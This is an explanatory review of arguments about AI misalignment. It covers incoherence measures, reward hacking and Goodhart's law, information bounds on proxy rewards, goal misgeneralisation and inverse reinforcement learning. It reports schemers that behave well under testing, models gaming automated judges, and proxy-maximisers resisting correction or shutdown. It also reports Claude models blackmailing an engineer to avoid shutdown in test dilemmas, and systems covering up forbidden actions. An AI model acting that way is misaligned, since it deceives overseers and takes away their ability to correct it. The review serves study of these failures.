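Each GPQA question has one fixed answer, and the randomness in these experiments comes mostly from the examples placed in the prompt and the random sampling of words as the model writes. In the terms of a Markov decision process, this randomness is in the policy. In the coffee example, the robot has already chosen its action when it slips on the floor, so the randomness is in the transition function. An overseer can call the randomness in the AI's policy outcome uncertainty if she treats the AI as part of her environment, but it is interaction uncertainty if she treats the AI as another agent.

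The difference matters for the removal test. A developer can eliminate sampling noise by fixing the prompt and the random seed, so that the model gives the same answer every time. Variance then falls to zero, but if the repeated answer is wrong, the error remains and now counts as bias.

If the overseer knew in advance which runs would go wrong, she could avoid failures caused by random variation by discarding those runs and using another. But if every run made the same mistake, she would have no good run to choose. The erratic-failure argument therefore needs chance in the AI's behaviour. It is less clear whether the argument is about misalignment, because a wrong answer to a science question is stronger evidence about an AI's ability than about its aims.

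### Criticism and tests on newer models

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM objected that measuring incoherence as a ratio of variance to error does not match the word's ordinary meaning. A model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would score as highly incoherent although it almost never failed. A commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to randomise, so skilled play could count as incoherence. In reply, one of the researchers agreed that the name had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency".

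The experiments did not settle the dispute about schemers, AI systems that hide their aims until it is safe to act on them. RobertM argued that the experiments assume there are no such systems. The researchers replied that a schemer would show up as bias, since it consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted. But the bias would show up only if the schemer acted on its aims while someone was measuring. A schemer that behaved well during tests could look harmless, making only ordinary, scattered mistakes.

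Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more technical problem. They invented sets of nine answers to a question with three options and scored them with the original code:

| Correct answers | First wrong option | Second wrong option | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible score for incoherence, because when the most common answer is correct, the bias term almost disappears and nearly all the error counts as variance.

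Measuring incoherence as a share of errors can make it appear to rise with scale. Suppose a weak model gives the same wrong answer all nine times on one question and is right six times out of nine on another. Three of its 12 errors differ from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is about 0.25. A stronger model that makes only one error across both questions scores about 1, even though it contradicts itself less often.

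Graham and colleagues then tried four other measures on the same data, such as how often two answers to a question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three families. The claim that larger models become more erratic on hard questions therefore looks weak. The link with reasoning length has somewhat better support, because it also appeared on open-ended safety questions. There, Hägele and colleagues measured the scatter of the answers directly rather than using the ratio.

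The evidence on newer models is more limited, but it suggests that they answer consistently. Graham and colleagues asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, 175 short, clear questions, repeating each question 20 times. Another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. On average, a model's answers to a question covered the equivalent of 1.06 positions. In the token gambles, Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash also hardly varied between runs, though Claude Opus 5 varied more.

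However, neither study tests the length finding, because the questions were short and Graham and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it low. We still don't know whether current models become erratic over a day-long task.

### Votes, loss limits and reversible actions

The most direct way to reduce scatter is to sample repeatedly. If three independent runs each err 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote errs only when at least two of them do, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. With five runs, this falls to about 0.9%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the general pattern with o4-mini on GPQA, where averaging E answers made the variance proportional to 1/E and left the bias unchanged.

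Taking a majority vote among three runs reduces errors only to the extent that the runs' errors are independent. If all three runs fail on the same 10% of questions, the vote also fails on 10%. If each run still fails on 10% but only half of its errors are shared and the rest are independent, the vote fails on about 5.8%. Voting increases errors when each run is usually wrong. If each run errs independently on 60% of questions, the vote errs on about 65%. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that they are right, although disagreement is a useful warning.

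Voting also has to happen before the AI acts. As Hägele and colleagues point out, an agent usually can't reset the world and try again. It can draft a command several times and compare the drafts, but once it has deleted a database, sampling again won't restore it. This makes reversible actions valuable. In the example with a million actions and a one-in-a-million failure rate, suppose backups and delays let people undo 99% of failures. The chance of at least one permanent failure then falls from 63% to about 1%.

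A limit on worst-case loss works even when nobody can undo a bad result. A gambler with the same 51% odds of doubling her stake who bets only 2% of her money each round would still have 82% of it after ten straight losses. But the limit also lowers her expected gain over ten rounds to 0.4%, against 22% if she bets everything. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a spending cap or access to only one copy of the data. The designer can set such a cap without getting the agent's attitude to risk right, but she has to know which losses are possible. The cap also has to cover all copies of the agent together, since a thousand agents with a $1,000 limit each can still lose $1 million in total.

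## Arguments that need a wrongly specified objective

An AI can also go wrong in a world without chance events if it pursues a slightly wrong goal very well. The designer cares about the true reward but sets the AI to maximise a stand-in, the proxy reward. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true one. According to a well-known argument, an AI that is good enough at maximising an imperfect proxy will eventually produce terrible results, however well it understands the world.

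### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

The idea goes back to Goodhart's law, a saying from economics that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes evidence of this in language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised a language model's answers to score well on an imperfect reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and found that the answers' scores from a stronger reward model could eventually fall. This happened both with reinforcement learning and when they picked the highest-scoring of many answers.

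Suppose a language model gives ordinary answers 90% of the time, good answers 9.99% of the time and, once in 10,000 times, a false answer that sounds brilliant. An automated judge gives these answers 0, 1 and 2 points, but their true values are 0, 1 and −10. Developers commonly train such a model to maximise its average score minus a penalty for departing from the original model. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses the ideal solution to this problem, in which training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(λ × score) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here λ is the optimisation pressure, which is larger when the penalty is weaker.

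| Optimisation pressure λ | Average score from the judge | Average true value | Share of false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 1.07 | −0.40 | 12% |
| 10 | 1.96 | −9.52 | 96% |

Moderate pressure helps, because it mostly makes good answers more common. Strong pressure favours the false answers, which score even higher. The judge's average score rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Checking a few hundred answers from the original model probably wouldn't reveal it either, since the judge is right about 99.99% of them.

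*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same process in real systems. Strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the judge's training data. The survey adds that the result rarely looks like total collapse, because the model learns to look good under evaluation. A judge's errors can have many causes, including human raters who see too little of the work, but the arithmetic in the table is the same for all of them.

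Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) described four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, each a way for a proxy to fail: a high score may be partly error, the link between measure and goal may not hold at extreme values, raising the measure may not cause the goal to rise, and other people may game the measure. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that leaving something out of the proxy can be enough to make it fail. Their example is a content recommender whose designer values ad revenue, engagement, diversity and community well-being equally. Because resources are limited, the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100.

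Suppose the recommender starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. If its proxy counts only revenue and engagement, it will increase those two at the expense of the others. The total reaches 20 when all four are at 5, but the recommender keeps trading them off until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, where the total is about 14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found general conditions under which the total eventually falls below any given level, provided that a neglected quantity can fall far enough.

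### Worse than ideal and catastrophic

A wrong proxy does not necessarily make things worse than they would be without the AI. The coffee robot with the wrong penalty for spills earns the customer 5.5 points a trip when 7 were available, but a customer without a robot gets no coffee. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that theoretical work usually compares an AI with the best possible one, a comparison that cannot distinguish a small benefit from a loss.

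One of their examples is Fluri and colleagues' (2025) paper on learned reward functions, subtitled *Low training error does not guarantee low regret*. Fluri and colleagues measured regret as the shortfall from the best possible value, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible values. If the best value is 100 and the worst is −100, a regret of 0.4 means a value of 20. This is a gain if the world without the AI would be worth 0, but a loss if it would be worth 50.

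Marklund and colleagues therefore use two other reference points. The baseline value V∅ is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the AI. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with her preferences. (Formally, it follows the probability distribution with the shortest computer program among those that are independent of the true reward.) Performance V is *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

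V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅.

The number η is thus the share of the existing benefits that the AI destroys. Marklund and colleagues calculate a baseline value of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0 for a small grid world where a human has been moving things towards a state she likes and would keep doing so. An AI that lowers the expected value to 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic. A robot that knocks over a vase also does harm, but its η is close to zero.

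They illustrate the orthogonal value with the computer game Minecraft, in which players build cities out of blocks. Making every block random would destroy the city, which its designer would see as a catastrophe. A designer with a phobia of spiders would hate a city of giant spider-shaped buildings even more, but only a malicious AI would set out to build one. The usual worry about misalignment concerns an AI that is indifferent to what people want, so the orthogonal value is a more relevant comparison than the worst possible outcome.

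### How much a proxy has to convey

In March 2026, the same three researchers had proved a lower bound on how much information a proxy must contain about the true reward for a capable AI to maximise the proxy safely. In their model, an outcome o is the full sequence of the AI's future observations, and ρ*(o | π) is the probability that policy π leads to o. The true reward is r*(o) and the proxy is r̂(o), on a scale where 1 is best. The AI knows ρ* and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. For example, a coding agent whose proxy counts outages might loosen the safety thresholds of an electricity grid.

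Suppose that the designer requires an expected true reward of at least V†, the safety threshold. Their Theorem 1 states that the proxy must then satisfy

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × d(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here I(r*; r̂) is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, or how many bits the proxy conveys about what the designer wants. The attainability p is the chance that a capable agent aiming for a particular outcome could bring it about, averaged over the environments that the designer thinks possible, for whichever outcome has the highest such chance. V̄ is the expected true reward if the AI maximises a proxy that contains no information about r*, and σ̄ is the matching standard deviation. The function d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two biased coins:

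d(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The information required is the number of bits needed to pick out a good enough outcome, multiplied by the number of separate times the proxy has to do so. With a safety threshold of 0.5 and an uninformed level V̄ + σ̄/2 of 0.01, picking out one such outcome takes 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. If the attainability is one in a million, the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits.

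The researchers explain the multiplication with a toy case in which each action always leads to the same outcome. Each outcome is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0), and with the numbers above, one in 100 is good. Each outcome also has one of a million labels, assigned at random, and only outcomes with one particular label are attainable. The AI knows which label that is, but the designer has to fix the proxy without knowing. The AI then brings about the attainable outcome that the proxy scores highest.

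If the proxy is unrelated to the true reward, the highest-scoring outcome under any label is good only 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information about the outcomes with that label, and raising it to 100% takes log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. Knowing which outcomes are good under one label doesn't help with the next, so reaching 50% on a million labels takes at least 2.3 million bits. The designer cannot reduce this total by concentrating on some labels and neglecting others, because the number of bits needed per label rises ever faster as the required success rate goes up.

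The toy case also includes a reason why an incompetent AI would be safe. Most outcomes are bad, but the researchers assume that most policies, say 90%, lead to good ones. This resembles a world that people have already arranged to suit themselves, where aimless behaviour leaves most things as they were. An AI that picks a policy at random then achieves 0.9, while one that skilfully pursues an unrelated proxy achieves 0.01.

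A file of 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, smaller than many photographs. But a designer who conveyed her wishes only by choosing between pairs of outcomes would need at least 2.3 million choices, because each choice provides at most one bit. A proxy with 100,000 bits could achieve an expected reward of at most about 0.07. The researchers expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the preferred ones turned out to be unattainable.

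### Who has to be ignorant

The AI in this argument does not need to be ignorant of anything. It already knows how its actions affect the world, and it could also know exactly what the designer wants, since it would still maximise the proxy. This differs from the off-switch game, where the robot's aim was the human's utility and knowledge of that utility changed what it did. In the toy case, the removal test gives these results:

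| Change | Effect on the failure |
|---|---|
| The AI also learns the true reward | None, because it maximises the proxy |
| The AI no longer knows which outcomes are attainable | Vanishes, because an uninformed policy achieves 0.9 |
| The designer knows the true reward in full and enters it | Vanishes |
| The designer knows which label is attainable before she writes the proxy | Shrinks, because the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 |

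The argument requires the designer to be ignorant of the true reward, whereas ignorance in the AI would be protective. In the last row, a designer who could convey 1,000 bits would fail if she had to prepare for every label, but could succeed if she knew which one applied. Her failure therefore depends both on not having specified her values and on not knowing what the AI will be able to do.

Marklund and colleagues distinguish empirical uncertainty, which is ignorance of facts, from *specification uncertainty*, which is a designer's ignorance of which computer program would express her preferences. They assume that she could write this program if she had enough time. In their model, all uncertainty about the true reward is specification uncertainty, while uncertainty about the environment can be of both kinds.

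Specification uncertainty is a form of model uncertainty because it concerns what to value. To remove it, the designer would have to work out her own preferences in detail, since better sensors or more experiments on the world would not be enough. If she gives the AI an unfinished proxy and the AI treats it as final, the model is misspecified.

Marklund and colleagues also treat the probabilities in their model as the designer's beliefs, although many papers attribute them to the AI. They argue that an AI's beliefs are part of its design, so judging the AI by those beliefs would mean judging the design by its own standard.

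### Assumptions behind the bound

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. This is unrealistic, because it implies that learning one outcome is bad would reveal nothing about an almost identical one. The second theorem therefore assumes that outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and different groups have independent rewards. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance of attaining some outcome in a given group.

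How much the grouping helps depends on whether similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. Suppose each group contains a million outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a million. If the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, which the researchers consider the natural case, the proxy still needs 2.3 million bits. But if each outcome is attainable independently, the AI can reach at least one outcome in a group 63% of the time, and the bound falls to less than 4 bits. Human preferences also link different groups, since a rule such as "do not injure anyone" applies to a vast range of situations. Neither theorem accounts for this, and the researchers leave other forms of generalisation to future work.

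The bound also depends on how badly a capable AI with an unrelated goal would do. If it achieved 0.4 instead of 0.01, the requirement would fall from 2.3 million bits to about 29,000. An early version of the March work defined catastrophe by what such an AI would achieve, but Marklund and colleagues now call that definition problematic because it relies on non-obvious facts about the environment.

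The argument also assumes that the designer's preferences are independent of what is attainable. People's preferences developed in the world where the AI will act, so attainable outcomes may suit them better than this assumption implies. Marklund and colleagues themselves mention that people need oxygen and live on a planet that has it, because they evolved there.

Finally, the theorems cover only fixed objectives that score outcomes. They don't cover objectives that score how the AI does its work, such as whether it follows an approved procedure. They may not cover many current systems either, because developers often train a model for a limited time and then deploy it with its parameters frozen, so it does not explicitly maximise anything in use. The theorems don't show whether such a model still behaves as if it were maximising something.

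### Nearly correct proxies

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask whether testing a proxy could rule out disaster. They call a proxy catastrophic if maximising it with unlimited power is sure to lead to the worst possible state. In one example, an AI controls two railway switches with four combined positions. People value three of the positions at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. A proxy that agrees on the first three but gives the crash a value of 1 is catastrophic, although it is 75% accurate. With 20 switches there are more than a million positions, so a proxy could be over 99.9999% accurate and still catastrophic.

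This result applies when people regard no state as perfect. If they regard some states as perfect and distinguish at least three levels of value, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst one. A proxy that was right about even one perfect state might lead the AI there. If 10% of states were perfect, a test that limited errors to 10% would therefore exclude every catastrophic proxy.

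Such tests are not enough in a continuous world. Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic proxy will pass no matter how small the permitted error is or how rarely the proxy may exceed it. Their proof constructs such a proxy by adding a thin spike to the true value function at the worst state. They acknowledge that this construction is "not particularly natural" and that the theorem does not show how likely training is to produce such a proxy. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training can produce.

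A simple calculation points the other way. Let U(π) be the true value of a policy and Û(π) its value according to the proxy, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε for any policy. If π̂ is the best policy by the proxy and π* is the best in truth, then

U(π̂) ≥ Û(π̂) − ε ≥ Û(π*) − ε ≥ U(π*) − 2ε.

The designer therefore loses at most 2ε, however strongly the AI optimises. In the coffee example, the designer's figures are 2 points too high for the polished corridor and correct for the carpet, so the designer can lose at most 4 points and actually loses 1.5.

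The calculation is consistent with Cross and colleagues, because their proxies are close to the truth in most states but completely wrong in a few. On a scale from 0 to 1, ε is then 1 and the bound is useless. The calculation is also consistent with Theorem 1, because under that theorem's assumptions, a proxy accurate enough to guarantee safety would have to contain all the information the theorem requires.

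The disagreement is therefore about where a proxy is accurate. Ordinary tests measure accuracy on typical behaviour, while the 2ε bound requires accuracy on every policy the AI could find. By the same calculation, an AI that can choose only among policies for which the proxy is within ε of the truth will come within 2ε of the best policy in that set.

### Limits on optimisation

One response to a flawed proxy is to maximise it less. The third theorem from March 2026, which the researchers call Goldilocks' Law, shows that this can work even if the proxy contains very little information. It starts from the policies that look best without any knowledge of the particular environment or of the designer's particular wishes. The AI chooses a distribution P over policies to maximise

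λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where P₀ chooses evenly among those starting policies and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy with no more than that many bits and a pressure λ above zero that together do better than the starting policies. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may in truth be better than others.

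This establishes only that a suitable proxy and pressure exist. It does not show how to find them or guarantee a large gain. In the table of language model answers, the true value peaks when λ is about 3, but someone who saw only the judge's score would have no reason to stop there.

Developers commonly limit optimisation by penalising departures from a trusted model or by stopping training early, but both methods have drawbacks. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) considers the penalty in a simpler setting, where the reward has no errors. To come within ε of the best achievable value in that setting, a developer has to weaken the penalty roughly in proportion to ε, and a penalty that weak also permits large departures from the original model. Developers who stop training early need some measure of true performance, such as human judgments not used in training, to detect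 when the true value has started to fall.

The training path also seems to matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) examines a method that repeatedly replaces the trusted model in the penalty with the latest version. In theory, k such stages should produce the same policy as a single stage with a penalty k times weaker. In the experiments, the proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with repeated replacement.

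Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, a design that Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the actions that a trusted policy might take and picks at random from the top share q, so it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted policy. A quantilizer with q = 10%, applied to the language model answers, would give a good answer 99.9% of the time and a false one 0.1% of the time, for an average true value of 0.99. With q = 0.01%, it would give only false answers. The designer still has to choose q well, and disasters stay rare only if the trusted policy rarely causes them.

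### Correcting the proxy

Limiting optimisation leaves the proxy's errors in place and gives up some of the benefit. The alternative is to find and correct the errors, which is hard if people look in the wrong place. Dandapanthula and colleagues study a developer who can afford a limited number of expert labels to correct an automated judge before training. They prove that the loss from using the corrected judge is at most

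(β/2) × coverage factor × remaining error,

where β is the optimisation pressure. The coverage factor grows if training can make some outputs much more common than they were in the sample that the experts labelled.

Their method, envelope sampling, takes more of the labelled sample from unusual outputs that a model trained on the judge might come to favour. In their simplified example, the judge overrates 1,000 kinds of bad output, and the original model produces one of them once in every 1,000 outputs. Each label corrects the judge only for the output that the expert saw. If the developer labels outputs from the original model, even 1.8 million labels leave at least a 95% chance that strong enough optimisation will make the remaining bad outputs dominate. With envelope sampling, about 20,000 labels are enough to correct the judge on all 1,000 kinds with 95% probability.

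In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), envelope sampling reduced reward hacking, while labels from the original model did not. The theory assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually cannot verify this.

Designers can also keep correcting the proxy after deployment. They can comment on what the AI does, the AI can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can learn from its surroundings what people want. In the toy case with a million labels, once it is clear which outcomes are attainable, the designer has to give her views only on those.

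Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out what such updating requires in their model. At regular intervals, the human looks at the current state and gives the AI a new proxy made up of the things she would now gain most from improving. In the recommender example, she would switch the proxy to diversity and well-being once they had become scarce. They prove that this keeps improving her situation, up to a point, if the AI wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. If the AI can waste resources, no proxy is safe in the worst case, and she gets the best guaranteed outcome by switching the AI off immediately.

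The AI must also let the designer change the proxy. An AI that maximises its current proxy has the same reason to resist this as to disable an off switch. Updating the proxy therefore works best with an AI that treats it as evidence of what the designer wants.

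## Arguments that need wrong inferences from training data

An AI that treats its reward as evidence of what the designer wants still has to interpret that evidence correctly. Most training involves no such explicit inference and leaves the AI with whatever goal the data favoured. In both cases the AI may learn the wrong goal even if every reward is correct, because the data fit several goals or because the AI has a false theory of how people choose.

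### Goals that agree in training

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an AI system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that fitted its training data but was not the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known demonstration, using CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Only the coin earns points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

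Bayes' rule explains why more training of the same sort would not have helped. For two candidate goals G₁ and G₂ and data D,

P(G₁ | D) / P(G₂ | D) = [P(D | G₁) / P(D | G₂)] × [P(G₁) / P(G₂)].

If the two goals predict the data equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 9 to 1 for "reach the end" over "touch the coin". After 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, the odds are still 9 to 1. Then, in a level with the coin elsewhere, the agent reaches the end without touching the coin and gets no reward. If this result has a probability of 0.99 under the coin goal and 0.01 under the other goal, the odds become 11 to 1 in favour of the coin.

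A neural network's design and training method make some goals easier to learn than others, which works roughly like a prior, even though the network does not apply Bayes' rule explicitly. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to tend to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that bring rewards more often. It can be hard to predict which goal a network will learn. The same researchers trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although its training had not settled whether colour or shape was the goal.

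Real networks also need more than one informative example. In CoinRun, failures became much rarer when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

The removal test gives different results depending on who receives the missing knowledge and when:

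| Knowledge supplied | Effect on the CoinRun failure |
|---|---|
| The learner finds out during training that only the coin counts | Vanishes |
| The finished agent finds out what the designer wanted | None, if it already pursues the end of the level |
| The designer knows before training that the coin will move | Vanishes, if she can build such levels |
| The agent gets a map showing the coin | None |

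The argument therefore needs model uncertainty during training, both in the learner, which cannot tell the two goals apart, and in the designer, who does not realise that the difference will matter. The AI need not be ignorant of human wishes when it acts. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) says she used to fear that a robot told to clean a room would not recognise that people care about the house of cards on the table. Language models now contain such knowledge, but developers have no reliable way to turn it into the goal that training instils.

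### Training on cases where the goals disagree

The obvious remedy is to train on situations where the intended goal and its rivals call for different behavior. These situations are hard to find because the rival goal may be one that nobody has thought of. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that searches for such situations automatically.

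They call a training level *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal does badly on the true goal. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. If returns run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the levels are distinguishing, a policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best average can therefore end with such a policy whenever α is no larger than ε. For example, if α is 1% and ε is 2%, training can end with this policy, which may get a return of 0 in a world where every level is distinguishing.

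In minimax-regret training, an adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains to reduce it. Regret is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return on a level. If a mouse in a maze heads for a corner and ignores the cheese, its regret is high in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary supplies more of those mazes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mix of the levels. Because the agent can see which level it is in, some policy has no regret on any level. A policy within ε of the lowest worst-case regret therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level, and so on average over any mix. An adversary that chose levels for low return instead of high regret would not give the same protection, because it might keep choosing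 unsolvable mazes.

The researchers tested the idea in three small grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and keys are scarce in most training levels but plentiful in the test levels. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried training with none and with only distinguishing levels.

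Ordinary training went wrong in the corner and key games unless at least about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. Every regret-based method succeeded in the corner game at 1%. The strongest version combined an adversary that could edit levels with an exact calculation of regret, and it succeeded in all three games even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was distinguishing.

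That calculation needs the best possible score on each level, which is easy to work out for a small maze but not for most real tasks. When the level-editing adversary instead used the best score the agent had reached so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the key game. The agent rarely got a high score by chance on the distinguishing levels, so its regret there was underestimated. If training contains no distinguishing levels, the adversary helps only if its edits can create them.

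The method requires that the designer can train on the distinguishing situations and that the reward is correct in them, but nobody needs to know the proxy goal in advance. Training on those situations is hardest when a single mistake would be disastrous. For example, developers cannot give an AI real opportunities to take over a power grid and correct it each time it does. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, an essay on controlling what AI systems are motivated to do, describes "generalization without room for mistakes" as the most fundamental problem in this area.

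In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent called ACE reportedly learned the right goal without any information about reward in the new situations. It kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, and then pursued the coin. But from levels without rewards, a learner can discover only that the two goals conflict. By Bayes' rule, it cannot learn which one the designer meant unless it already assumes some link between the levels and her intentions. ACE's success must therefore depend partly on assumptions in the algorithm that happen to suit this game.

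### How far alignment training carries over in language models

Developers of large language models face the same problem on a bigger scale. Reece (2026), in *Alignment and distrust*, quotes an essay by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of AI alignment because capable systems end up in settings increasingly unlike those they were trained in.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov and colleagues think this happened mainly because safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas the dilemmas had the models use tools. They suggest that in this unfamiliar setting the models fell back on what they had learned from stories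 about AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude.

They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved across three dilemmas, which involved blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The amount of data is in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

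| Extra training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data looked much less like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to give advice. Training on it still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data built to resemble the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit, where training on test-like cases had brought little improvement.

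This fits the Bayesian picture. A model trained only on examples of good conduct in one kind of dilemma could learn to be honest and respect oversight, or just to behave well in that kind of dilemma. Explaining the reasons for the conduct makes the narrower lesson fit the data less well. The quality of the explanations mattered too. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to match Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act. When the researchers left this step out, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. They acknowledge, though, that they cannot fully explain several of their results.

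In other experiments, training models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Automated research has produced similar improvements. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained on, in longer behavioural audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

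Models still misbehave outside such tests. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), from Anthropic, mentions recent cases in which Claude and other systems directed cyber exploits at real people or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These cases do not contradict the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training data carry over much better than others, and both they and Chen and colleagues measured success with tests that researchers had designed, so their results are weaker evidence about situations that nobody has thought to test.

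### False theories of how people choose

An AI can also learn what people want through inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes their behaviour and works out which reward function would explain it. To do this, it needs an assumption about how people choose, such as that they always pick the best option, or that they usually do but make random mistakes.

Suppose a café customer values fruit 1 unit more than a pastry, but the pastries are at eye level, which adds 2 units to their pull. She chooses with probabilities proportional to e^(value + pull), so she takes the pastry 73% of the time. An AI that knows this formula but ignores the pastries' placement will conclude that she values the pastry 1 unit more. Even after 10,000 choices, when its estimate has a standard error of only about 0.02, it will still wrongly conclude that she prefers the pastry.

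Here the AI has a misspecified model of the customer, and knowing about the display would correct it. Merely considering a possible display effect would not be enough, because "prefers pastry, ignores the display" and "prefers fruit, follows the display" both predict 73%. As in CoinRun, these observations never change the odds between them. Moving the fruit to eye level would distinguish them, because the customer would then take the pastry about 5% of the time if the display matters and 73% if it does not.

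Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argued that any behaviour fits many combinations of values and biases, and that choosing the simplest combination does not reliably give the right one. The AI therefore needs some assumptions about people that do not come from their behaviour alone.

Some errors in those assumptions are harmless. Suppose the café puts both foods at eye level, so the customer usually takes the fruit. An AI that thinks her choices are more random than they are will overestimate how strongly she prefers fruit, but it will still rank fruit first. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this result for the standard model of noisy choice. Errors about her patience are more serious. If she takes a small coffee now instead of a large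 one in ten minutes, an AI that assumes she doesn't mind waiting will conclude that she likes small coffees. In a 2024 follow-up, Skalse and Abate found that very mild errors in the theory of choice can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

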